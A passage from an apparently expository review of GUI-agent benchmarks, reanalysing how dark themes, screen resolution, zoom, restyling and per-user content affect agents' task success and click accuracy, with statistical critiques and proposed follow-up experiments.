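| Gemini 3 Pro with UI-Venus-72B | 35% | 35% | 30% | 15% |
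| GPT-5.1 with UI-Venus-72B | 40% | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| Average | 19.4% | 19.4% | 11.1% | 2.8% |

The dark theme made no difference on average. Two agents did better with it, two did worse and five solved the same number of tasks. GPT-5.1 lost ten percentage points, but that is two of the 20 tasks. Giving the instructions in Chinese instead of English also had little effect on the average (18.9% against 20.0%), although GPT-5.1 fell from 40% to 15%. Dark themes may have a different effect in web applications, where each publisher chooses its own colours.

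The tablet is the only variant with a clear effect. Its average net drop is 8.3 points, more than two fifths of the successes on the phone. Seven of the nine agents solved fewer tasks on it and none solved more. Gong and colleagues conclude that agents depend heavily on upright phone layouts. Their tablet also has a larger screen, a different orientation and about 60% more pixels, and any of these could have contributed. The extra pixels mean that screenshots must be shrunk more for a model with a low limit on input pixels.

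In the last two agents, Gemini or GPT-5.1 plans and UI-Venus-72B clicks. UI-Venus-72B solved one tablet task alone and six with Gemini planning. It evidently located elements on the tablet well enough to complete those six, so poor grounding does not explain all its failures when it worked alone. The comparison is rough, because locating one described element is easier than deciding on a whole action.

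Gong and colleagues emphasize the last column, the share of tasks that an agent solves in every version, and call the near-zero results extreme brittleness. The repeated runs on identical OSWorld desktops showed that this share would be low even if the interface never changed. Running the original version five times would have shown how much of the near-zero score comes from the variants.

Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, find larger losses from display changes. They ran eight open models from the GUI-Owl and UI-TARS families on clean and altered versions of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a widely used phone benchmark. One group of alterations changes text size, theme, display density, screen size and orientation. A second inserts pop-ups and other unexpected screens, and a third delays or drops the agent's taps. Overall success fell by 13 to 36 points. Display changes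 caused the largest and most uniform drops across models, and delayed or lost taps caused the smallest.

Liu and colleagues attribute both results to the agents repeating a tap that had no effect. This works if the phone failed to register the first tap. But if the button has moved because the text grew or the screen turned, the agent keeps tapping the old spot without looking for the new one. The image imitator in B-MoCA had a cruder form of the same weakness, since it too had associated functions with positions on the screen.

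The group average for screen changes doesn't isolate theme or density, because it also includes different date formats and partly loaded pages, which remove or alter information, not just appearance. *RealGUINoise* likewise counts shrunken text and a switch to landscape among its types of mobile interface noise.

### The same app with another user's content

Two people with identical phones and settings still see different screens, because their chats, songs and recommendations differ. Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, tested how this affects an agent. They filled ten simulated apps, including versions of Reddit, Spotify and WeChat, with items suited to the interests of ten invented users. The content changed but the menus, buttons and screen structure stayed the same, so the appearance changed only incidentally, when a list came in another order or a long title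 took up a second line.

Each user has the same 120 tasks, such as opening a certain post or playing a recently played song. Half of the tasks target an item that all users have, and their instructions are identical for everyone. The other half target one of the user's own items. Each request has two phrasings, one with the item's visible name and one with a hint about it.

Six open models solved 50% of the 1,200 tasks on average, with rates for individual users ranging from 43.8% to 53.1%. Some of that 9.3-point gap is chance. With 720 results per user, ten equally hard user profiles would typically show a gap of five or six points if the results were independent. Each model solved only 17% to 26% of the tasks for all ten users, which also partly reflects ordinary variation between runs.

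Park and colleagues also split the tasks into subgoals. The share of subgoals the models achieved was 7 to 15 points lower (12 on average) on screens where the content depended on the user than on screens that were the same for everyone. But the two kinds of screen also require different actions. The shared screens mostly require pressing a tab or a menu entry, while the personal ones require picking one item out of a list, often after scrolling, which would be harder even if all users had the same list.

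In a fairer comparison, limited to the personal screens, all six models achieved fewer subgoals when the target was one of the user's own items than when it was an item that all users shared. The gap between personal and shared screens also widened from 12 points to about 14 for the users' own items. The models completed 46.6% of whole tasks with the users' own items and 53.5% with shared ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. The typical error was choosing the wrong item. One agent opened a post with a similar title instead of scrolling on to the right one, and another played the wrong video from a list in which the right one was visible. Both chose a plausible item too early or without checking its name, and neither had trouble with a changed layout.

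Training on varied users helped, and the evidence for variety is clearer than in B-MoCA. Park and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL-8B on demonstrations, which raised its success rate from 47.5% to 55.1%. They then rewarded it for completing subgoals on personal screens, which raised the rate to 64.5% on users it had not trained with. When they increased the number of users in this second stage from one to eight, with the same number of practice runs, success rose by 8.6 points. They had chosen the training tasks partly by how earlier models performed on the test users, so the gain could be smaller on an entirely new set of users.

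## Themes, fonts and screen resolution in OpenApps

The Android studies do not settle how themes affect agents. In VenusBench-Mobile, the dark theme made no difference on average, but each agent had only 20 tasks. AndroidReality reports results only for a larger group of display changes that includes the theme. Meta's research lab FAIR built OpenApps to measure such changes separately and released it in November 2025. It consists of six small web applications whose appearance and content researchers set in configuration files.

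In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on different versions of the same apps, in more than 10,000 runs. One screenshot agent almost stopped working when they switched the apps to a dark theme. In a further experiment, this happened at only one of three screen resolutions.

### The apps, their versions and the tasks

The apps in OpenApps are a to-do list, a calendar, a messenger, a map, a code editor and an online shop. The team wrote most of the code from scratch in Python, and it can run on a single ordinary processor. Each app reads its settings from a text file. The example file for the calendar lists its events and sets a white background, dark grey text, the font, the base letter size (16 pixels), the roundness of the button corners and the spacing. Editing a line produces another version of the app with the same functions.

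The file also defines what appears on the screen separately from what goes into the accessibility tree. An empty box, for example, has one text on the screen and another in the tree. Changing the colours or the font doesn't affect the text in the tree, so an agent that reads the tree gets the same description of the page in every theme.

Ullrich and colleagues compared a default version with seven others. Three change the appearance, using a dark theme, a black-and-white theme or a hard-to-read font. The other four change the content by translating it into German, lengthening the descriptions, or adding misleading or adversarial text, such as a banner stating that the task is complete. In the main experiments, each version changes only one of these features.

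The 15 tasks are short, such as adding "Buy milk" to the to-do list, deleting a conference deadline from the calendar, removing a saved place from the map or forwarding a message. A program then checks whether the app's data match the state the task requires, for instance whether the list now contains the new item. This check doesn't depend on how the page looks or which steps the agent took, so it cannot cause a difference in score between two versions.

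### Success rates under each theme and font

Every agent in the table received a screenshot and the accessibility tree, except UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which received only the screenshot. Kimi-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6 are open models that are not specialised in operating interfaces. The figures are averages over all 15 tasks.

| Agent | Default | Dark theme | Black and white | Hard font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
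| GPT-4o | 78% | 81% | 82% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 69% | 77% | 76% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (screenshot only) | 41% | 5% | 42% | 43% |
| Kimi-VL | 21% | 12% | 29% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% |

The dark theme cut UI-TARS's success rate by 36 percentage points, or nearly nine tenths. The other two appearance changes did not affect its success rate. With the default appearance, it removed a saved place in 93% of attempts, emptied the shopping cart in 91% and added a to-do item in 80%, but it never duplicated a calendar event or forwarded a message. It never removed a saved place in the dark theme, but always did so in black and white and with the hard font.

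Most of the other differences are small enough to be chance. Each score comes from a modest number of attempts, as the task-level percentages show. GPT-4o forwarded a message in 14.29%, 28.57% and 42.86% of attempts on three versions, or one, two and three successes out of seven. The default version had more attempts, often 14 to 17. Claude probably had about five attempts per task in the dark theme and ten on the default. Given those numbers and the variation between attempts that Ullrich and colleagues report, Claude's six-point drop has a standard error of four or five points, which is the typical size of a difference produced by chance alone. GPT-4o scored higher on every changed version than on the default, which also suggests noise, since a harder-to-read font is unlikely to help.

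Kimi-VL is the exception among the agents with the tree. Its score fell by nine points in the dark theme, a loss of more than two fifths of its few successes and about three standard errors by the same rough estimate. The black-and-white theme raised its score by eight points. So the theme may affect an agent that reads the tree, perhaps because the screenshot distracts it or because it relies on the screenshot for part of the task.

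The task-level swings that Ullrich and colleagues highlight are weaker evidence. GPT-4o's success at forwarding messages ranged from 0% to 43%, but the 43% came from the hard font and the default scored only 7%. If these are three successes in seven attempts and one in 14, a gap at least this large in the hard font's favour would arise by chance about one time in eleven. The task was also listed because it had the largest swing of the 15, and picking the most extreme case makes a chance result more likely.

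### Why the accessibility tree matters here

The agents in the table differ in how they click as well as in which model they use. Claude and GPT-4o could click an element by giving its number in the tree, as the GPT-4V agent did in OSWorld's window test. UI-TARS had to locate the element in the screenshot and give its coordinates. The stability of the two stronger models in the dark theme is therefore weak evidence of how well they read dark screenshots.

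A smaller experiment shows how much the tree contributed. On navigation, to-do and calendar tasks, GPT-4o with the tree succeeded every time in the default look, the dark theme and German. With only the screenshot, it succeeded 11% of the time in both the default look and the dark theme. Neither result can show whether the theme matters, because the tasks were too easy with the tree and too hard without it.

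In this experiment, UI-TARS scored 67% with the default English content, which left room for its score to rise or fall. It scored 75% in German but 0% in the dark theme, and 11% in each of two settings that combined the dark theme with another variation. The dark-theme failure therefore recurred in a separate set of runs, though with the same apps and agent.

Ullrich and colleagues tested UI-TARS on adding items to the to-do list with three popular colour palettes, the fonts Inter, Roboto and Open Sans, and three more languages. It succeeded every time except with Roboto, where it scored 33%. Roboto is a plain and very common typeface, and the experiment had only three tasks, so the low score may well be chance. The palettes had no visible effect, but UI-TARS also solved all three tasks in the default version, so these tasks might not reveal a mild effect.

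### The dark theme at three resolutions

Ullrich and colleagues then ran UI-TARS at three screen resolutions in each of the four appearances.

| Resolution | Default | Dark theme | Black and white | Hard font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920×1080 | 69% | 6% | 64% | 76% |
| 1280×720 | 63% | 61% | 52% | 70% |
| 480×320 | 48% | 47% | 42% | 42% |

The net drop from the dark theme is 63 points at 1920×1080. It is two points at 1280×720 and one point at 480×320, and chance could easily explain both of these smaller drops.

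The other three appearances all scored best at 1920×1080, so the high resolution was not the problem by itself either. Going from 1280×720 to 1920×1080 added six points in the default look. If the effects of theme and resolution simply added up, the dark theme's score would have risen by about the same amount, from 61% to about 67%. Instead, the agent scored 6% with the dark theme at 1920×1080. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the value of another.

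The main experiments must have used a screen close to 1920×1080, or one that causes the same problem, because their 5% result in the dark theme matches only the top row. If OpenApps had used 1280×720 as its standard resolution, the dark theme would have looked harmless for UI-TARS. Most studies change one factor at a time from a fixed baseline, so the choice of baseline can determine whether they report a large effect or none. VenusBench-Mobile found that dark themes make no difference, but it tested only one phone resolution, so its result could also depend on that choice.

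UI-TARS has a default score of 41% in the appearance table but 69%, 63% and 48% in the resolution table, so the two tables must summarise different runs or different tasks. The resolution test probably used fewer tasks. If it kept about nine of the 15 and dropped those that UI-TARS almost never solves, the 41% would become 68%. The same adjustment would raise black and white from 42% to 70%, the hard font from 43% to 72% and the dark theme from 5% to 8%. The top row of the resolution table has 64%, 76% and 6%, which is a fair match for tests with so few attempts. Scores within the resolution table are comparable if every cell used the same tasks, but scores from different tables are not comparable.

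A 480×320 screen has about 7% as many pixels as a 1920×1080 one, so it shows less of an app at once. The gain from higher resolution in the light versions may therefore come from less scrolling rather than a sharper picture.

### Testing the low-contrast explanation

Ullrich and colleagues suggest that lower contrast in the dark theme might explain the failure. The usual measure of contrast compares the brightness of two colours on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white:

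contrast = (brighter + 0.05) / (darker + 0.05)

Contrast ratios range from 1 for two identical colours to 21 for black on white. The light settings in the OpenApps calendar example put dark grey text on white, with a contrast of about 15.4, but the blue used for buttons and links has a contrast of only about 3.4 against white. Dark themes can have similar text contrast. Material Design's *Dark theme*, Google's guidance for designers, recommends at least 15.8 between white body text and the dark surface behind it.

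The resolution table is a better test of the low-contrast explanation than any guideline. The theme's colours, and so their contrast, are the same at every resolution. If low contrast alone made the buttons unreadable, UI-TARS would also have done badly in the dark theme at 1280×720, where it scored 61%. This score is also evidence against the idea that the model saw too few dark pages in training, unless the few it saw were only at certain sizes.

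Contrast could still matter in combination with size. An agent's program might shrink a 1920×1080 screenshot to fit a pixel budget but pass a 1280×720 one at full size. Shrinking blends thin strokes with the background, so a light stroke one pixel wide, reduced to two thirds, keeps only about two thirds of its difference from the dark surface. Barely legible text could become illegible, while dark text on white, which starts with more contrast, would stay legible. Wang and colleagues found that models locate elements less accurately on zoomed-out pages.

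However, this explanation has to account for a fall from 61% to 6%. Tasks with large buttons should remain doable at smaller sizes than tasks with small text, which would leave a score somewhere in between. Failure on nearly all tasks is easier to explain if one early step fails, such as recognising the right app on the start page, because every later step depends on it.

A general fault in converting coordinates is not the cause, because it would have ruined the results for all four appearances at 1920×1080, and the results for three of them were good.

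The page itself may be at fault. At a large window size, the dark theme might draw an icon or a label in almost the same colour as its background, or leave part of the page unstyled. *OpenApps*' results for the other agents don't rule this out. GPT-4o solved 81% of the tasks in the dark theme, but it had the tree and could click a button that was invisible in the picture. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate such agents, rates OpenApps well for reading the full state of the apps and for varying appearance and content independently, but notes that the tasks come from templates with no separate automated validation. Having a few people complete the tasks in the dark theme at 1920×1080 would show whether the page or the agent is at fault.

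The experiments that would establish the cause of the collapse are easy to run. The project's website, Meta's *Building Blocks for Digital Agents Research*, gives the location of the dark theme's colour settings for the map, so anyone can calculate the contrast. Researchers can apply a theme to one app at a time, so they could darken only the start page and see whether the collapse follows. They can also switch off the accessibility tree to test other models on the screenshot alone. Brightening the dark theme's text and changing nothing else would test the contrast explanation directly.

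### Action loops and wrong apps

The agents' action logs give some idea of where UI-TARS went wrong. Ullrich and colleagues count an action loop whenever an agent repeats the same action or short sequence of actions. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes clicked the same element dozens of times in a row. Across agents, failed runs averaged 1.5 loops and successful runs 0.20.

UI-TARS averaged about 2.2 loops per run in the dark theme and about 1.2 in the default version. Much of this increase comes from the agent failing more often in the dark theme. If its successful runs average 0.2 loops, like those of the average agent, its failed runs in the default version must average about 1.9. At that rate, the 95% failure rate in the dark theme would produce about 1.8 loops per run, which would explain more than half of the increase. The remainder suggests that the agent also got stuck more often within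 a failed run. The number of loops hardly changed for the other agents, and for Kimi-VL it was slightly lower in the dark theme.

An agent that repeats an ineffective action behaves like the phone agents in AndroidReality, which tapped a button's old position after it had moved. Looping explains why an agent fails to recover from its first mistake, but not what caused that mistake.

Visits to wrong apps are more informative. Ullrich and colleagues measured how often an agent opened an app unrelated to the task, which they call misunderstanding the user's intent. For UI-TARS, the rate rose from 5% in the default version to 50% in the dark theme, but it was 5% in black and white and 2% with the hard font. For GPT-4o and Claude, which could read each app's name in the tree, the rate was zero in both the default version and the dark theme.

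"Misunderstanding" is a doubtful label for what happened in the dark theme, because the instruction was identical and the agent had no reason to understand it differently. More likely, it meant to open the right app and clicked the wrong icon, or mistook one app's icon for another's. Either would be a grounding failure. The label fits better when the text on the page has changed, as with misleading descriptions, where the rate for UI-TARS was 37%, because such text can change what the agent thinks it should do.

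UI-TARS did, however, produce fewer invalid actions in the dark theme, averaging 0.71 per run compared with 2.12 in the default version. Its most common invalid actions include "finished" and "wait", which are in the model's own vocabulary but which OpenApps did not accept. An agent tries to report that it has finished when it reaches the end of a task, so the drop would be expected if most of the dark-theme runs never got near the end.

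The same list shows that UI-TARS also lost actions because it wrote its scroll command in a form that the program rejected, a weakness in the setup that affects every version. An agent that cannot scroll reliably will struggle to reach targets below the visible part of the page. This may partly explain why UI-TARS's success fell from 41% to 19% when Ullrich and colleagues lengthened the descriptions, and why it did worst on the smallest screen.

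### The range from 63% to 4%

The paper's summary highlights a different agent, Kimi-VL, whose average success "fluctuates from 63% to just 4%" across versions of the apps. Three features of the calculation make this range wider than the effect of appearance.

Kimi-VL's lowest scores came from content changes. Averaged over all 15 tasks, it scored 21% in the default version, 2% in German and 2% with adversarial descriptions. With appearance changes, its score ranged from 12% (dark theme) to 29% (black and white).

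The figures also leave out tasks that an agent never solves in any version. This is reasonable for measuring sensitivity, since a task that always fails cannot respond to a change, but it stretches the scale. For Kimi-VL the published numbers fit if seven tasks remain:

29% × 15 / 7 ≈ 62%

2% × 15 / 7 ≈ 4%

On this scale, the default version scores about 45%, the dark theme about 26% and the black-and-white theme about 62%. Scores therefore vary by roughly 36 points when only the appearance changes.

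The 63% score is from the best of the eight versions, not the default. Switching from the default version to German would lower Kimi-VL's score from about 45% to 4% on these seven tasks. Even if the versions were equally hard, chance would produce some gap between the best and worst of eight scores. With about eight attempts per task, that gap would be about seven points for Kimi-VL on the scale of all 15 tasks. The observed gap on that scale is 27 points, so most of it is real.

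### Deviation within one version and across versions

Most benchmarks run an agent on one fixed copy of an application and measure its reliability by the variation between repeated runs. Ullrich and colleagues compare this with the variation when the results from all versions are pooled. For Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS, the pooled standard deviation is more than twice as large.

The task of removing a saved place shows why. UI-TARS succeeded in 93% of attempts in the default version, none in the dark theme, and all in black and white and with the hard font. The standard deviation of a single result (1 for success, 0 for failure) is about 0.25 within the default version and zero within each of the other three. When the four versions are pooled with equal weight, the average success rate is 73% and the standard deviation is 0.44.

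In general, with *p* the success rate in one version and *P* the average over all of them,

*P*(1 − *P*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p* between versions

The left side is the variance of the pooled results. The first term on the right comes from chance variation between runs on the same version, and the second comes from differences between versions. Repeated runs on one fixed version, such as an unchanged OSWorld desktop, can measure only the first term.

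However, standard deviation is an awkward measure of reliability unless it is read together with the success rate, because an agent that always fails has a deviation of zero. UI-TARS has an average within-version deviation of 0.24 in the default look and 0.10 in the dark theme, so by this measure it is more reliable in the dark theme, where it hardly ever succeeds.

The pooled figure also depends on the choice of versions. Ullrich and colleagues aim to describe the variety an agent meets in use, where dozens of calendar apps look different, but they selected their eight versions deliberately and included adversarial banners and a font chosen because it is hard to read. Adding more versions like the default would lower the pooled deviation, and adding more severe ones would raise it. The comparison is good evidence that a single version understates the variation, but a user can't tell from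 it how much variation to expect.

### Newer models

OpenApps tested models from 2024 and 2025. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the agent with the largest theme effect, completed 22.6% of the tasks in *APPSim-Bench* (2026), which uses simulated phone apps, while Claude Opus 4.7 completed 50.3% and GPT-5.5 49.7%. That benchmark uses different apps and doesn't vary the theme, so it doesn't show whether the stronger models would cope with the dark theme at 1920×1080.

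No later study appears to have repeated the theme and resolution experiments with models released in 2026, although researchers still use the apps. *Capable but Careless* (2026) ran fifteen agents on scenarios set in OpenApps, partly through the visible interface with a limit of 20 actions. However, it tested whether agents pass on private information, such as a colleague's prenatal screening results in a to-do list of mostly ordinary work items.

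The effect of themes is least clear for agents that work without the accessibility tree. Ullrich and colleagues tested only two of these under a changed theme, UI-TARS and GPT-4o, and GPT-4o performed too poorly without the tree to show an effect. They also used only short tasks in the theme tests. They wrote ten longer tasks, such as looking up an event in the calendar, messaging its title to a friend and adding a related to-do item, but report scores on these only for the default version. GPT-4o with the tree earned 22% of the available credit there, and UI-TARS earned 10%. The effect of themes on longer tasks in these apps therefore remains unmeasured.

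## Browser zoom, restyled pages and smaller text in GUI-Perturbed

In OpenApps, a dark theme almost stopped one agent from completing tasks, and the agent's visits to the wrong apps suggested that it was clicking the wrong icons. GUI-Perturbed, a single-click test that Wang and colleagues published in April 2026, can show such errors more directly than a whole-task test because it measures each click separately. Hit rates fell by 3 to 8 percentage points when the researchers zoomed the pages out to 70%. Restyled pages and smaller text changed many individual results but barely changed the average.

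### Pages, models and instructions

The 390 items come from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded visits to real websites that stores each page so that a browser can reopen it. At 70% zoom, a 100-by-30-pixel button shrinks to 70 by 21, and its 14-pixel letters shrink to just under 10 pixels. The version with smaller text shrinks letters less, from 14 pixels to 11.2 and from 12 to 11.

The restyled version uses styles such as neobrutalism (thick outlines and flat, strong colours) and glassmorphism (translucent panels over a blurred background). Its results always combine the new style with the shuffled buttons. Wang and colleagues did not test dark mode on its own either. If the random styles include a dark one, its effect is averaged with those of the other styles. That average could hide large differences between styles, since in OpenApps only one of the themes harmed UI-TARS.

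The three models have the same architecture and differ only in their later training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the general-purpose base. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the agent that failed in the dark theme of OpenApps, adds training on interface data. GTA1-7B starts from UI-TARS-1.5 and adds reinforcement learning that rewards clicks on the target. The full training method for UI-TARS-1.5 is not public, so a difference between it and the base cannot be attributed to any one part of its training.

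Wang and colleagues also varied the instructions. A direct instruction names the target, as in "Click on 'Submit' button". A relational instruction gives the target's position relative to a neighbour, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". To write one, their program finds the nearest clickable element and states whether the target is above, below, left or right of it. Each model answered every instruction twice, once after writing out its reasoning and once without.

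Three models, two kinds of instruction and two reasoning modes give 12 comparisons for each altered version. Every comparison covers the same 390 items, which makes 4,680 matched pairs per version.

The screenshots probably reached the models at full size, because the program that prepared them accepted images of up to about 12.8 million pixels, more than a 3840×2160 screen contains. Any loss of detail on the zoomed pages would therefore come from the browser, not from shrinking the screenshots to fit a pixel limit.

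### The results for zoom, style and text

The zoom lowered every model's average hit rate for both kinds of instruction. Each rate below is the mean of the runs with and without written reasoning.

| Model | Instruction | Original page | 70% zoom | Net drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1 | Direct | 92.8% | 89.2% | 3.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Direct | 91.0% | 84.9% | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Direct | 86.9% | 83.6% | 3.3 |
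| GTA1 | Relational | 65.8% | 57.8% | 7.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Relational | 35.0% | 29.6% | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Relational | 45.0% | 40.1% | 4.9 |

The zoom raised UI-TARS's miss rate from 9% to about 15%, an increase of two thirds, and GTA1's by half. The drops in accuracy look modest because the models rarely miss a direct instruction on the original page.

Adding up all 12 comparisons for each version gives a clearer view of how the three changes differ.

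| Change | Hits that became misses | Misses that became hits | Flip rate | Net drop (points) | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 | 9 of 12 |
| Restyled and shuffled | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 | 1 of 12 |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 | 0 of 12 |

Zoom and restyling flipped almost the same share of results between hit and miss. After a zoom, two hits became misses for every miss that became a hit. Restyling produced nearly as many gains as losses, so an agent on a restyled page is about as accurate as before but fails on different buttons. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish robustness, which the net drop in accuracy measures, from consistency, which the flip rate measures.

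### McNemar's test on these counts

Suppose a changed page is exactly as easy for a model as the original. Some results will still flip, but each flip is then equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from an even split. With *L* losses and *G* gains, its statistic is

χ² = (|*L* − *G*| − 1)² / (*L* + *G*)

A value above 3.84 would come up by chance less than 5% of the time, the usual cut-off for significance. The subtracted 1 is a continuity correction, which makes the test slightly less likely to give a significant result.

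In a typical comparison for Qwen2.5-VL with direct instructions, the zoom flipped about 51 of the 390 results, with roughly 32 losses and 19 gains. The test statistic is 12² / 51 ≈ 2.8, which is not significant, although the hit rate fell by more than three points. With 51 flips, losses would have to exceed gains by at least 15 items, or 3.8 points, for the result to be significant. The test is therefore too weak to detect an effect of one or two points, so the nonsignificant results for restyling and smaller text do not show that these changes are harmless.

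The single significant result for restyling is weak evidence by itself, because 12 independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 46% of the time even if restyling had no effect.

When fewer than 25 results flip, Wang and colleagues replace the formula with an exact coin-toss calculation. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the standard exact version because it is overly conservative and can miss real differences. That hardly matters here because, although GTA1's results for smaller text with direct instructions have fewer than 25 flips, the net drop was only 0.4 points.

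It is tempting to get a stronger test by pooling all 12 comparisons:

zoom: (485 − 241 − 1)² / 726 ≈ 81

restyling: (378 − 320 − 1)² / 698 ≈ 4.65

Both figures exceed 3.84, which would make the harm from restyling significant and contradict the conclusion of Wang and colleagues, but neither is a valid test. The formula assumes that the flips are independent, while the pooled data contain the same 390 steps 12 times. If the zoom makes one button illegible, all three models may miss it in both reasoning modes, and that one button then counts as six losses. The models are also related, since each of the later two was developed from the one before.

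Medical researchers have a remedy for repeated answers. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* compares patients' answers with their relatives' answers to many questions, and uses an adjusted McNemar test by Durkalski and colleagues that first adds up the results within each pair of people. Applied to GUI-Perturbed, the adjusted test would add up the 12 results for each step. If *d* is the number of losses minus the number of gains at one step, the statistic becomes

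χ² = (sum of *d*)² / (sum of *d*²)

Wang and colleagues do not publish *d* for each step, but their totals are enough to bound the statistic. No step can have more than 12 flips, so the sum of *d*² for the zoom is at most 12 × 726 = 8,712, and the statistic is at least 244² / 8,712 ≈ 6.8. The harm from zooming therefore passes the test even if all 12 results for a step always flip together.

The restyling result does not survive the worst case, where the statistic is 58² / 8,376 ≈ 0.4. The statistic falls below the significance threshold of 3.84 once the sum of *d*² exceeds about 876, only a quarter more than the 698 expected if the flips were independent. That much overlap is likely because the same models saw the same pages, so the pooled evidence that restyling is harmful is probably not statistically significant. This calculation still treats the 390 steps as independent, though some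 probably come from the same websites.

### Flips that have little to do with appearance

A flip rate of 15% means little unless we know how often results flip when pages hardly change. Wang and colleagues report no repeated run on the original pages to measure this. They give two slightly different sets of counts for UI-TARS on the zoomed pages, 169 losses and 79 gains in one place and 162 and 76 in another. These probably come from separate evaluations. If so, the totals are fairly stable, but they don't show how many individual results changed between the two.

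*MVP* (2025) gives a rough baseline from an experiment with GTA1. Adding a 28-pixel-wide border to the images of ScreenSpot-Pro, a test on high-resolution desktop screenshots, moved the predicted click by 193 pixels on average, even though nothing inside the application changed. The average is probably that large because a minority of clicks jumped to a distant part of the screen.

GTA1 was right on 49.8% of the images with a single prediction, and on 57.5% if a hit from either of two predictions counted, one with the border and one without. If the border did not change its overall accuracy, both predictions were right on 2 × 49.8 − 57.5 = 42.1% of the images, and exactly one was right on 15.4%, which is the flip rate. In GUI-Perturbed, GTA1 flipped on 15.9% of items after the zoom and 15.6% after restyling, averaged over both kinds of instruction.

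The two tests use different images, so the match is partly a coincidence. But a border that no user would notice can flip about as many answers as a new visual style. Most of the flips on restyled pages may therefore come from the model's general instability rather than from difficulty with unfamiliar styles. The evidence that zoom does harm is that more answers flipped from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

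### Remembered positions or smaller targets

Wang and colleagues attribute the zoom result to models memorizing absolute positions at a fixed scale, so zooming moves elements away from where the models expect them. They report that models sometimes clicked whatever element now occupied the target's original position, but they do not count these clicks or estimate how many would land there by chance.

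Zooming out also makes every target smaller, which alone should lower the hit rate. At 70% zoom, a target keeps 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of its area. Suppose a model recognises every button and has no memory of positions, but its clicks scatter vertically around the button's centre with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. It hits a button 20 pixels high about 95% of the time. If the button shrinks to 14 pixels and the scatter stays the same, it hits about 84% of the time. For a button originally 40 pixels high, the hit rate barely changes. If 30% of targets were originally 20 pixels high and the rest 40, the average hit rate would fall by just under four points, which is within the range of drops that Wang and colleagues measured for direct instructions.

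*MedSPOT* (2026), a test on medical software, also provides evidence that size matters. The smallest elements were the hardest to locate for all models, even when the researchers moved the boundaries between small, medium and large. In the main analysis, the boundary for "small" was equivalent to a square of about 29 by 29 pixels on a 1920×1080 screen. Small elements in such software also tend to sit in crowded toolbars, so size is not the only thing that makes them hard to locate.

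The restyled pages are evidence against the memory explanation. Shuffling the buttons also moves them away from their usual places, so a model that relied on remembered positions should lose more hits than it gains on these pages, but the model lost only slightly more. The evidence would be stronger if Wang and colleagues had reported how far the buttons moved, because swapping two neighbouring buttons shifts each by less than the zoom shifts an element on the far side of the page.

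"Memorising positions" can mean that a model has learned where a button sits on a particular page, or that it has learned that search boxes are usually near the top. Zooming out does not affect the second much, because a search box at the top of the page stays near the top.

An example in the blog post by Wang and colleagues shows how hard single cases are to interpret. UI-TARS was told to click the "View Deal" button for a certain flight. It clicked the right button on the original page, but at 70% zoom it clicked a fake "View Deal" button in an advertisement. Because both buttons had the same label, the model had to identify the right one by its flight number, which was now in smaller print. Wang and colleagues do not say whether the advertisement was where the real button had been. The model may have been unable to read the small print, which would explain the error at least as well as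 memory of the button's position.

Crowding is a third possible cause. If the browser window stays the same size, a page at 70% zoom shows about twice as much content, so there are more wrong places to click. Controlled experiments in *Spatially Stable GUI Grounding via Zoom Consistency Loss* indicate that models recognise their targets well enough but lack a stable focus on cluttered, high-resolution screens.

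*AdaGround* (2026) comes close to separating the effect of target size from that of crowding. The researchers gave a model either the whole screen or a crop, each at the original scale or at four times the area. Enlarging the whole screen made the median target about 1.7 times as wide, but accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose by only 0.4 points, no more than chance could produce. Cropping without enlarging raised it by 8.1 points. On the easier test ScreenSpot-v2, cropping lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, presumably because it removed useful surroundings.

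That result makes a pure size explanation less likely, because larger targets should have been easier to hit if clicks scattered by a constant number of pixels. It does not rule that explanation out, because enlarging a finished screenshot adds no detail, whereas zooming out a page removes some. A model may gain nothing from enlarging the same image of the text and still do worse when the text gets smaller.

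### An experiment to separate position from size

Zooming changes both the size and the position of a target. To separate the two effects, researchers would need two more versions of each page, one that changes only the target's size and one that changes only its position. They could control the position by placing the page on a larger blank canvas and sliding it.

| Page | Target size | Target position | Expected result if models remember positions | Expected result if size is the cause |
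|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Full | Original | Baseline | Baseline |
| Original, moved | Full | Where the zoom would put it | Lower | Same as baseline |
| Zoomed, moved back | 49% of the area | Original | Same as baseline | Lower |
| Zoomed | 49% of the area | New | Lower | Lower |

All four versions should show the same elements, with blank space around them, so that crowding stays constant. A fifth version could fill the blank space with the extra content that a real browser shows at 70% zoom, and comparing it with the fourth would measure the effect of crowding. Since a 28-pixel border can change a prediction, the researchers would also have to test each page in several slightly different positions and average the results. Otherwise the models' general instability would hide an effect of a few points.

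Researchers could test whether remembered positions or smaller targets explain the lost hits by running the models again on the pages Wang and colleagues have already published. The dataset includes the target's rectangle in every version. If a page shrinks to 70% towards its top left corner, a target at (1000, 600) moves 350 pixels to (700, 420), while one at (100, 60) moves only 35 pixels. If models rely on remembered positions, the lost hits should cluster among targets that moved a long way, and many of the wrong clicks should land near the old coordinates. If size is the cause, the lost hits should cluster among targets that were small to begin with, and the wrong clicks should land just outside the new rectangle.

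### Types of failure

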